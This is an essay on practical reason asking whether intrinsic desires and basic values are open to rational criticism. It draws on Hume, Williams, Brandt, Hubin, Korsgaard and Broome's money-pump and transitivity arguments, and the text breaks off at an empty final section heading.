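# Basic Values, Intrinsic Desires and the Rational Criticism of Preferences

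## The question and the terms it needs

People defend their preferences with reasons and expect others to do the same. Hardly anyone doubts that a preference can rest on a mistake about the facts. But philosophers who study practical reason (how people ought to decide what to do) disagree about whether reasons can also count against the things a person wants for their own sake, or against the standards she uses to rank everything else. Michael Smith has worked on this problem since his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) asks whether such "intrinsic" desires are open to reasoned criticism and, if so, what about them makes this possible.

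A woman has two job offers. A job at a hospital would do more good for other people, and a job at a studio would leave her more free time. She prefers the hospital, and a friend asks her why. She answers that she would do more good there. He asks what good she has in mind, and she says that the patients would be in less pain. When he asks why she wants that, she has no further reason to give, because she wants it for its own sake.

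Her desire for the hospital post is a *derived desire*, one she has because of a more basic desire and a belief, here that her work there would ease the patients' pain. Her desire that they suffer less is an *intrinsic desire*, a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to or an instance of something else she desires. Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* gives an everyday example of a chain of desires, in which someone wants to put money in a vending machine because he wants a candy bar, and wants the candy bar because he wants to satisfy a craving.

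The words "or an instance of" cover cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), in which a man wants to be civil and tolerant and therefore wants not to yell at a drunk outside his window. Keeping quiet is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it, but his desire to keep quiet is still derived. People can also want something both for itself and for the sake of something else, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. That desire counts as intrinsic as long as he wants the thing at least partly for itself.

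### Where the answers stop

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagined a similar conversation. A man asked why he exercises says that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume argued that a chain of things wanted for the sake of other things cannot go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account. He attributed these ultimate ends to sentiment, not reason.

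Hume's claim that the chain ends is easier to accept than his account of what it ends in. The woman might have ended with "pain is bad", which sounds more like a judgement than a feeling, and the regress argument alone doesn't rule this out.

The friend's question is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) separates motivating reasons, which answer the question why someone did something, from normative reasons, which count for or against doing it. Only the normative kind is a *reason* in the sense relevant to criticism, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude rather than one that merely explains it. If the woman spent years looking after a sick parent, that may well explain why other people's pain moves her. The explanation could continue through her upbringing and her biology long after she has nothing more to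 say in defence of the desire. Smith makes a sharper case for the distinction by pointing out that a perverse agent can act on a consideration that he himself sees as counting against what he does.

Suppose the friend now asks her to justify giving the pain of strangers more weight than her own evenings. She could appeal to something else she cares about, such as being a useful person, and say that useful people take posts like this one. He can then ask her to justify caring about usefulness. Or he could supply the standard himself and tell her that a sensible life includes leisure. If she cares about being sensible in that way, he has again appealed to something she already cares about. If she doesn't, she can ask what his standard has to do with her.

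Any attempt to judge an intrinsic desire faces a dilemma, because the standard it uses comes either from the agent's own motives or from somewhere else.

- If it comes from her motives, it seems to be one more desire. The criticism then sets one of her desires against another, and nothing yet shows why that one should be the judge.
- If it comes from elsewhere, it applies to her whatever she wants, but its authority over her needs an account. Someone has to explain why ignoring it would be a mistake in her reasoning, and more than a failure to share the critic's concerns.

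The best-known position on the first side is the Humean view, on which reasons for action rest on the agent's desires and intrinsic desires are not in themselves contrary to reason. (Whether Hume held it is controversial.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a problem for this view as three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of hers. The second is that an act is morally wrong for a person only if there is a reason for her not to do it. The third is that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire. The encyclopedia's example is Hitler's order of genocide. Suppose the order served some of his desires and frustrated none. Then the first claim implies that he had no reason to refrain, and the second that the order was not wrong, but according to the third it was wrong. Different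 philosophers have rejected each of the three claims, and many prefer to reject the first.

Dropping it leads to the other side of the dilemma, where the standard's authority is missing. Saying that a fully rational person would care about the standard doesn't supply that authority if "fully rational" only means "moved by all the reasons there are". It just repeats that the standard gives her reasons, without explaining how. An account of rationality with more content might do better.

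### Values, preferences and criticism

A *basic value* is a standard that an agent uses to rank and justify options and does not derive from a further standard. The woman's concern for people in pain may be one. Basic values seem to offer a middle position between the two sides. They are the agent's own, so it is fairly easy to explain why they influence her, and they are standards, so they seem to be more than inclinations. The dispute is about whether a basic value is more than an intrinsic desire.

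Basic values and intrinsic desires at least don't coincide, since someone can have a sudden wish to walk home barefoot, for no further reason, without holding barefoot walking as a value. Hubin describes values as the concerns by which people define who they are and what their lives are about. But he also counts them among a person's "conative" states, which include wanting but not believing, and he argues that a theory that based all reasons on the agent's values would still be Humean. If he is right, an appeal to basic values stays on the first side of the dilemma and only narrows the set of motives used to judge preferences.

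A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The woman also wants free time and would like the studio's hours, but she prefers the hospital because she ranks it higher once she has considered everything.

*Rational criticism* is the charge that an attitude is mistaken or defective by a standard of reason, as distinct from harmful, immoral or disliked. If the friend objects to the hospital only because he will see less of her, he dislikes her preference but has not rationally criticized it. Hubin points out that a Humean can still call a bad intrinsic desire immoral or imprudent, and can tell the agent that she has reason to rid herself of it because it interferes with other things she wants. The Humean denies only that the desire is irrational in itself.

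"Mistaken or defective" covers two failings. Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide our reasons, while the rationality of our desires and acts depends on our beliefs. If the hospital has quietly decided to close the ward, the woman has less reason to take the post than she thinks, but she is not irrational to want it. Smith counts such ignorance as open to reasoned criticism, even though most people would not call it irrational. The wider use is convenient here, since a friend who knew about the closure would certainly mention it.

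### Why desires are not usually called true or false

Beliefs are easier to criticize than desires. If the woman believes that the ward has forty beds and it has twenty, her belief is false and she ought to change it. Nothing on the ward could show in the same way that her desire for less suffering is false. If the patients are in great pain, she has work to do in relieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true when they match the world, and desires to imperatives, which are fulfilled when the world comes to match them. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have called this a difference in *direction of fit*.

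The difference matters for criticism because beliefs can be judged by whether they are true. When two people's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of the beliefs is false. Smith observes that two people can have very different intrinsic desires, with each set perfectly coherent, and that it is then hard to say what would make either set non-arbitrary.

Intrinsic desires cannot be false, but it doesn't follow that they are beyond rational criticism. That conclusion needs the further premise that an attitude can be rationally criticized only for being false, which is open to doubt. An order cannot be false either, yet a sergeant who gives two orders that nobody could carry out together has made a mistake. Smith accepts that intrinsic desires are neither true nor false but still thinks a person's desires can be at fault for lacking generality, coherence or unity.

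The picture itself is disputed, and the encyclopedia finds little sign of agreement. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires, but it is hard to believe that the world ought to conform to a cruel desire. On another, the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, list the idea that the world should conform to our desires among the dogmas of the field. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that they are, and argues that this is consistent with the difference in direction of fit. If desires were beliefs of that kind, a desire could be wrong in the same way as any other belief.

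### Two uses of basic values

People use basic values for two easily confused purposes. One is to rank options that serve different ends. The hospital is better for helping others and the studio is better for free time, so something has to settle which advantage matters more. The other is to supply reasons against a preference, which would let the friend tell her that taking the studio would be a mistake.

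The key term for the first purpose is *commensurable*. Two options are commensurable when one is better than or preferred to the other, or when the two are exactly equal. If the posts were exactly equal for the woman, one extra day of holiday at the studio would be enough to decide between them. But she might well find neither post better and still be undecided after learning of the extra day, in which case the posts are incommensurable for her.

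Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that this is a relation among options, not among the objectives they serve. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Another shopper may neither prefer one of these bundles to the other nor be indifferent between them. Whether the relation holds therefore depends on the shopper's preferences, and the fact that doing good and having free time are very different things isn't enough to establish it.

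Authors disagree about whether "incommensurable" and "incomparable" mean the same thing. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two items incommensurable when no single unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable when no positive relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. On her usage, incommensurable things can often be compared. There may be no unit that measures both justice and mercy, but a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's mercy in letting a driver off. She adds that things can be compared only in some respect, as when cheese is better than chalk in taste. Joseph Raz treats the two words as synonyms.

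The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has changed how it uses the word "incommensurable". The 2021 revision of its entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) encouraged readers to reserve the word for cases that lack a unit of measurement. The revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025) applies it to two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang also uses the word in this second sense, which is more useful for questions about preference because a person can know which post is better without knowing by how much.

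Basic values can be used to rank options and to criticize preferences, and a person can accept one use and reject the other. A Humean can accept that the woman's values rank every pair of posts she could be offered, and still hold that nobody, including her, could rationally fault that ranking. Someone else may think that values give decisive reasons against some preferences but leave many pairs of options unranked. Wang mentions the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody finds hard. A person who is sure about that choice can consistently deny that anything ranks the hospital against the studio.

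The two can differ even when the ranking is complete. Suppose that the woman's own values rank the hospital above the studio, but she finds that she prefers the studio. The friend may say that she is making a mistake, while the woman may say that she has just learned how much her free time is worth to her. The ranking cannot settle which of them is right, because the question is whether it had any authority over her preference.

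Criticisms of her preference differ widely in how much they assume, and the least disputed assume the least. The friend might tell her that the ward is closing, or that another job would do more for patients, which requires only the facts and the ends she already has. He might show that her preferences don't fit together, which requires a standard of consistency. To say that she has weighed the two posts badly, he needs a way to rank options that serve different ends. He assumes more if he uses her own values to criticize one of her desires, argues that her desires should follow from what she believes to be good, or appeals to what an ideal agent would want, meaning an imagined version of her without certain faults such as ignorance. The most disputed criticism relies on reasons she has regardless of what she desires. If a designer set an agent's goals, it is less clear whose values a critic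 would be appealing to.

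## Checking the beliefs and means behind a preference

Even Hume, who denied that reason could ever oppose a desire, accepted that a critic can challenge the beliefs behind one.

### Hume's two exceptions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and he uses arithmetic only to find out what sum will pay it. Reasoning can likewise show that one thing causes another, but nobody takes an interest in that connection unless she already cares about one of the two.

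Hume's other argument concerns the nature of passions, by which he meant both desires and emotions. A belief represents the world and can therefore fail to match it. Hume claimed that a passion represents nothing, and that a man's anger no more refers to some other thing than his being more than five feet tall does. He held that being contrary to reason consists in that kind of mismatch, so no passion can be contrary to reason by itself. The claim that passions represent nothing is strong, since anger is normally anger at somebody. The more modest idea that desires have a different direction of fit from beliefs would have served him nearly as well.

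But a judgement can accompany a passion, and the judgement can be false. Hume therefore allowed two cases in which people may call a passion unreasonable:

- The passion rests on the supposition that something exists when it doesn't, as when someone dreads a burglar and the noise downstairs is the cat.
- The person acts on the passion but chooses means that won't achieve the end, because she is wrong about causes and effects.

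Even in these cases, he added, the judgement is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. Where there is no false judgement, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. It is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what one admits to be one's own lesser good. The last example is perhaps the most striking, because the person already agrees with the critic about which good is greater.

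Hume also thought that we lose a passion as soon as we see the mistake behind it. On this view, a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it isn't. This seems too optimistic, since a nervous passenger may accept every statistic about air safety and still want to get off the plane. Her wish is hard to fault by Hume's test, because she has no false belief to correct.

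Hume thought people believe that reason and passion conflict because they mistake some desires for reason. Desires such as benevolence and the love of life are so calm that people notice them mainly by their effects. On this account, when someone refuses a third drink for the sake of her health, her desire for health is stronger than her desire for the drink.

### Tracing a desire to its source

Hume's exceptions suggest a procedure. The critic asks whether a person wants something for its own sake. If she doesn't, he looks for the more basic desire behind it and the belief that connects the two, and he repeats this until he reaches an intrinsic desire. Then he tests each connecting belief. Some will be about causes, and others about whether one thing is part of another or meets the criteria for being what she wants.

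In Hubin's example, Gil wants Gwendolyn's attention and learns that she is attracted to well-muscled men. He sees the Charles Atlas Body Building Course advertised in a comic book and wants to buy it, but the course will not give him muscles.

Gil wants to buy the course because he believes it will build his muscles, and he wants muscles because he believes they will attract Gwendolyn's attention. Suppose he wants her attention for its own sake. His desire to buy the course loses its support because the course won't build muscles. He still has a reason to build them, since he is right about her tastes, and a friend could suggest a gym. This procedure gives no grounds for criticizing his desire for her attention.

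A crude Humean view, on which every desire gives a reason, implies that Gil has a reason to buy the course. Hubin rejects this conclusion because it isn't the advice Gil wants. Gil wants to know how to get the muscles, not what would get them if his beliefs were true.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, considers the beliefs it would be reasonable for an agent to have, as well as the facts and the agent's actual beliefs. Buying the course makes sense given what Gil believes, but not given what he ought to believe, assuming he ought to be suspicious of advertisements in comic books.

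Preferences need a further check, because a person who ranks one option above another may have overlooked some of the preferred option's other consequences. Hubin discusses W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which Mr White wishes on a magic paw for two hundred pounds to pay off his house. He gets the money as a result of an accident that kills his son. Mr White was right that the money would pay for the house, so a critic who checked only that belief would find no error. Hubin thinks that Mr White had some reason to make the wish but much stronger reasons not to.

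Mr White then wishes his son alive again, and what arrives at the door is apparently a reanimated corpse, mangled and partly decayed. Here, Hubin argues, he doesn't get what he wanted, because his wish left out most of it. People can also misdescribe their desires to themselves, and Hubin accepts that they can have false beliefs about what they want for its own sake. This is a difficulty for the procedure, because if the woman choosing between the hospital and the studio says she wants patients to be in less pain, when she mostly wants to feel needed, her friend will test the wrong beliefs.

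### Williams on what deliberation can change

Bernard Williams thought deliberation could do more than correct false beliefs. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he distinguished two ways to understand the claim that someone has a reason to act. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false if the act would serve none of her motives. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are. He called a person's whole set of motives her *subjective motivational set*, which includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things, as well as ordinary desires.

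Williams's best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams found it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If the man does drink it, his desire and his belief explain why, and the explanation has the same form as it would if the belief were true. This could be taken to show that he has a reason after all, but Williams rejected that conclusion because he wanted an account of reasons that would bear on the man's rationality as well as explain his behaviour.

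So he added two conditions. A desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if she wrongly believes that the act would help satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle fails the first condition. His desire for gin passes it, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy that desire. The conditions closely resemble Hume's two exceptions.

People can also have reasons they don't know about. If applications to the hospital close tonight and the woman thinks she has another week, she has a reason to apply today. Williams required the unknown fact to be fairly closely and immediately relevant to her actions. Otherwise, he thought, we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew the fact.

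Williams later summarized his view by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from the motives she already has. He interpreted this broadly. She might work out how to satisfy two desires by fitting one in before the other, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her, or work out what her end amounts to. For example, a person who wants an entertaining evening can't start looking for the means until she has some idea of what would be entertaining. When she settles on a concert, she acquires a new desire, and she needn't have corrected a false belief to do so.

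Imagination can have similar effects. Williams pointed out that someone may want a thing because she has never imagined concretely what it would be like, and may stop wanting it when she does. She may also discover something new to want. Suppose the woman knows that the hospital post involves night shifts. Her friend gets her to picture working the third one in a row, and the post loses much of its attraction, even though he has told her nothing she didn't already know.

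This goes well beyond Hume's two exceptions. The critic doesn't have to find a false belief and can sometimes change what a person wants for its own sake, but still has to start from that person's existing motives. Williams considered someone who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If his indifference doesn't rest on a false belief and no deliberation from his other motives would remove it, he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams added that we can seldom know all this about anyone. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

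Williams used a story by Henry James to test the external interpretation. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that if the family are right, Owen would acquire a motive to join by deliberating correctly. But Owen has no motive from which that deliberation could start, and if he had one, the reason would already be internal. Williams concluded that external reason claims are very plausibly all false.

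The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument, as most people read it, starts by assuming that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could motivate her under certain conditions. A defender of Owen's family can simply deny that assumption. Lillehammer's *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* instead questions the notion of a sound route itself. One worry is that somebody has to determine which routes are sound, which raises the familiar dilemma about whether that standard comes from the agent's motives or from elsewhere.

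### What full information would do

Williams didn't specify how much a person must imagine before her desires are in order. One answer is that she should imagine everything relevant, so a desire passes the test if she would have it when vividly aware of all the relevant facts. According to Hubin, nearly all Humeans have accepted something like this, and many of their opponents have borrowed it. The cautious version of the test only removes desires she would lose if she were vividly aware of those facts. More often, philosophers also let the test add desires, so that a person can have reasons based on desires she would acquire if she knew more.

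Richard Brandt developed a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person confronts a desire with relevant information by repeatedly calling that information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, someone may have disliked all dogs since one bit her in childhood. If she would lose the dislike by repeatedly reminding herself how few dogs bite, it is irrational by Brandt's standard, even if she never believed that most dogs bite. Brandt thus seems to have a way to criticize an intrinsic aversion using only facts and logic.

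*Brandt's Instrumentalism* raises the objection that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. Going over the facts until an aversion fades may be a good treatment, but a treatment separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which isn't obviously the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones. Brandt makes this problem worse by counting information as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants. If picturing a tannery would put someone off leather-bound books, then the tannery is relevant, even if it has nothing to do with what she values in the books.

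Hubin gives the example of a woman who loves the taste of tripe, the stomach lining of an animal. If she were vividly aware of where it came from, she would lose her desire to eat it and want never to eat it again. Merely knowing the fact might not affect her. She has no principled objection to eating stomachs and is only squeamish. Hubin thinks she has a reason to eat the tripe and, as things are, no reason not to. He calls the desire that vivid awareness would destroy a "truant" and the aversion it would create a "counterfeit".

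Brandt could not avoid this trouble by requiring plain knowledge instead of vividness, because people with lifelong aversions often know the facts perfectly well. Vividness also seems to help in some cases. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano although he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would want to donate.

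The same process changes both Denny and the woman with the tripe, but many people will feel that he would see something he had missed while she would only be disgusted. To treat the cases differently, a critic needs a view about which reactions to trust, and more facts about tripe or malaria seem unlikely to provide one.

Carlsmith suspects that the idea of an idealized self gets some of its appeal from simpler cases, such as the man with the petrol, where information only prevents a mistake about means. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her fully informed self have read it? She may now regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would regard it as a revelation. Even if her idealized self read every book, the order might affect what she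 ended up valuing.

It is also hard to choose among ways of idealizing a person. She could use the one she favours now, but she may be torn about that too, and she would be exempting her opinion about procedures from the scrutiny she gives her other attitudes. She could ask which procedure her idealized self would favour, but she would have to know which idealized self to ask. It doesn't help much if a procedure leads her to endorse it, since successful brainwashing might do the same. Smith requires an ideal agent to have coherent desires as well as information, which narrows the choice, but Carlsmith asks why coherence should override the desires a person would have to give up for it.

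The difficulty may matter less if most of the plausible procedures agree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and this may be enough to call brick-eating a mistake for him. In other cases, he thinks a person must decide for herself how far to defer to any of her hypothetical selves. A critic who tells her what she would want if she knew everything then gives her something to consider, which she can reject without making a mistake.

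Hubin prefers to leave people's intrinsic desires as they are and correct only the beliefs that connect those desires to action. This gives the results he wants for Gil and for the woman who likes tripe. It also means that the childhood dislike of dogs can't be criticized if the person has no further reason for it and it doesn't interfere with anything else they want.

### Why take the means at all?

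Now suppose the woman has no false beliefs. She wants people to be in less pain, knows the hospital post is the best way to achieve this, and wants nothing that competes with it. Then she lets the deadline pass. Hume's exceptions don't cover her, because she has misjudged nothing. Most people would still call her irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes taking suitable means to one's ends as an important part of practical rationality "by virtually any reckoning".

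It is harder to explain why she ought to take the means. She might have a further desire to be the kind of person who follows through, but then we would have to explain why she ought to take the means to satisfying that desire too.

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. As Hubin presents her case against Hume, it begins with the worry that if a person's ends are whatever she pursues, she can never fail to pursue them. He compares this to the king in *The Little Prince*, who keeps his subjects obedient by commanding only what they are going to do anyway. A Humean could avoid the problem by identifying a person's ends with what she has reason to want, but would then have accepted that reason can assess ends. If the Humean instead identifies them with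 what she "really" wants, Korsgaard argues, he needs a principle that people ought to pursue what they really want, and this principle is no longer about means.

Jean Hampton also argued that means-end reasoning depends on a norm whose authority doesn't come from desire. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* explains that this argument attracts opponents of desire-based views because a Humean who accepts one norm that holds whatever people want seems to have no principled ground for refusing others. That would be a serious loss for the Humean, but his opponents would still have to argue for any further norms, because a requirement to take the means to one's ends doesn't determine which ends to have.

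Finlay himself doubts that there is such a norm. He thinks it would have to be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow but could also violate. He finds interpretations of the norm that meet each condition, but none that meets both.

Hubin replies to Korsgaard that people plainly do fail to serve their own ends. He imagines a woman named Amelia who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She works hard to keep the peace because she thinks harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her mother would work. Amelia's ends therefore differ from what she pursues, and a Humean can tell her to change course without judging her ends. Hubin considers the principle that people ought to pursue what they really want to be a restatement of the Humean view, not an addition to it.

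Hubin recognizes that a deeper worry remains, which he also finds in Warren Quinn's work. Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, and couldn't see how this gave the man any reason to do it. Hubin agrees that a disposition alone gives no reason, since plenty of people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. But he admits that someone could add feelings of regret and pleasure to the disposition and still wonder how the combination could justify anything. If reasons pass from ends to means, it seems there must first be a reason for the end.

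Hubin's answer comes from the philosophy of law. A statute is valid because a more basic law authorizes it, and this sequence has to stop at some most basic law. Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic law had to be valid too, but he could only say that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart denied that the question of its validity arises. People in the society accept the basic rule, and calling a law valid just means that it meets the criteria in that rule. Asking whether the rule itself is valid is as confused as asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long.

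In the same way, Hubin argues that an act is rationally advisable for someone if it stands in the right relation to what she intrinsically values. Her intrinsic values are brute facts about her psychology, and there needn't be a reason for them, just as Hart's basic rule needn't be valid.

This reply avoids the regress but weakens the criticism. Hubin accepts that someone with the fundamental values of the Nazi party has reasons, in his sense, to promote them, and says he would urge that person to act against those reasons. If the friend tells the woman that she had a reason to apply to the hospital, he means only that applying would have served what she values. That may be all she wants to know when she asks for advice. But if she doesn't care, Hubin has nothing more to offer. He concedes that no one can refute a lack of interest, whereas Korsgaard wanted to explain why the woman ought to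 care.

Other philosophers have questioned whether there is anything to explain. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth, but his objections turned out to be special cases of a broader doubt about coherence, which Kolodny explored. The woman who missed the deadline has an end, a belief and conduct that don't fit together. If a person can have attitudes that don't fit together without being at fault, it isn't clear what she did wrong.

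## Checking preferences for consistency with one another

Before the friend questions what the woman wants, he can ask whether her preferences are consistent with one another. Many Humeans allow this kind of criticism. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls them *moderate* Humeans. They believe that no preference is irrational by itself, but that some preferences are irrational to hold together. An *extreme* Humean believes that no combination of preferences is irrational.

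Moderate Humeans accept the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends as one limit. The other limits they accept are requirements of consistency, which decision theorists state as axioms. A critic who relies on these consistency requirements doesn't seem to need any view about what is worth wanting.

### What the axioms require

*Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a diner prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli, he must prefer tiramisu to cannoli.

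*Independence* applies to lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. If a person prefers A to B, then for any third outcome C and any probability *p* above zero, she must prefer a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C. For example, if the woman prefers the hospital to the studio, she should prefer a coin toss between the hospital and a warehouse job to a coin toss between the studio and the warehouse job. She gets the warehouse job on tails either way, so only what she gets on heads should affect her preference.

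In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what follows from these two axioms and two others. One is completeness, which requires a person to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The other is continuity, which implies that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. They proved that if her preferences meet all four axioms, there is a *utility function* u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that she prefers a lottery L to a lottery M exactly when

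Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) > Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ in L and M. Each sum is the lottery's *expected utility*. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

We can find the woman's utility function by assigning the hospital a utility of 1 and the warehouse a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the studio for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of the hospital and a 20% chance of the warehouse, the studio has a utility of 0.8. A coin toss between the studio and the warehouse then has an expected utility of 0.4, and one between the hospital and the warehouse has 0.5, so she prefers the second, as independence requires.

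These numbers describe her preferences but don't justify them, since a man who consistently wanted strangers to suffer would have a utility function too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, is careful to say that such an agent acts "as if" she were maximizing expected utility. If the friend asks why she prefers the hospital, she can't answer that it has more utility, since it got the higher number only because she prefers it.

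### Maurice and the money pump

Broome's example of inconsistent preferences is a man named Maurice. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering. His preferences form a cycle and so violate transitivity.

The *money pump* is a traditional way to show what is wrong with a cycle. Suppose Maurice is planning to stay at home, and would pay £10 to act on each of his preferences. A travel agent offers him a mountaineering trip instead for £10, and he accepts. She then offers to change the trip to Rome for another £10, and he accepts again. Finally, she offers to let him stay at home after all for £10. He accepts, and is back to his original plan but £30 poorer.

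It isn't obvious how much this proves. If Maurice never meets such a travel agent, his cycle costs him nothing, and if he sees the whole sequence coming, he may refuse her first offer. Even if he does lose money, that is a harm, and a harmful preference needn't be irrational. The pump is more convincing as an illustration. Maurice could have stayed at home for free, but by acting on his own preferences he ended up paying £30 to do so. He would have a similar problem without any travel agent if he could choose freely among all three holidays, because he would always prefer one of the others to the one he picked.

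Maurice has a defence, though. He says that if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home he would look like a coward, whereas nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. He therefore distinguishes staying at home when the alternative is Rome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. He ranks the resulting four options, from best to worst:

1. home when offered Rome
2. Rome
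3. mountaineering
4. home when offered mountaineering

This ranking agrees with all three of his original choices and contains no cycle.

It also gives him a reason to refuse the last swap. By the time the travel agent offers to cancel Rome, Maurice has already had the chance to go mountaineering, so staying at home would mean backing out of it. He ranks that option last, so he keeps Rome. He has paid £20 for something he prefers to what he would have had by refusing every offer.

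This assumes Maurice still minds about the earlier offer. If only the latest offer matters to him, he will pay the third £10, and the travel agent can start again by offering him mountaineering. Each new offer makes staying at home worse for him, so he would keep losing money even though his ranking is transitive.

Redescriptions like Maurice's are often reasonable. Mamou discusses an example from Amartya Sen, in which a friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. This looks like a cycle only if the description of the options omits which choices are polite. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about taking a biscuit. Whether it is polite to take it isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit, so a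 realistic account of people's preferences has to describe the options in more detail.

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

Broome's worry is that anyone with cyclical preferences can use Maurice's defence. His argument, which Mamou reconstructs in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with a cycle can split each option according to what else was available.
2. If people may split options whenever they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
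3. So there must be some limit on redescription if transitivity is to rule anything out.
4. To set the limit, one has to say which differences between options can justify preferring one to the other.
5. This implies that some single preferences are irrational, because they rest on differences that justify nothing.
6. A Humean cannot accept that any single preference is irrational. She must therefore either give up transitivity as a limit on people's choices, and become an extreme Humean, or stop being a Humean.

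Step 2 holds because transitivity only applies when the same option appears in more than one comparison. Once Maurice has split every option, "home when offered Rome" appears only in the comparison with Rome, and "home when offered mountaineering" only in the comparison with mountaineering. He can form a preference between these two ways of staying at home, but nobody could offer him a choice between them. Broome calls a preference *practical* when the person could face the choice, and concludes that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

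Broome suggests two ways to set a limit. Under the *principle of individuation*, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward isn't such a difference, Maurice has only one option of staying at home, and his preferences are cyclic again. The *rational requirement of indifference* allows Maurice to distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. On the same assumption about looking like a coward, he would have to rank both ways of staying at home equally, and no transitive ranking that did so would fit his choices.

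On either proposal, someone has to decide whether looking like a coward is worth caring about. A Humean might accept that it is, and so not criticize Maurice. But she would also have to be ready to call someone else's distinction silly, for instance if he preferred home to mountaineering only when the travel agent wore green. According to Broome, a Humean can't say this about a preference consistent with the man's other preferences.

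Independence has the same problem, as an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Independence rules out this combination because the two choices differ only in the 89% of cases where both options give the same result, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. But people can reply that getting nothing is worse if they passed up a guaranteed £1 million. If that makes it a different outcome from getting nothing in the second choice, they haven't violated independence.

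### Letting the agent decide what matters

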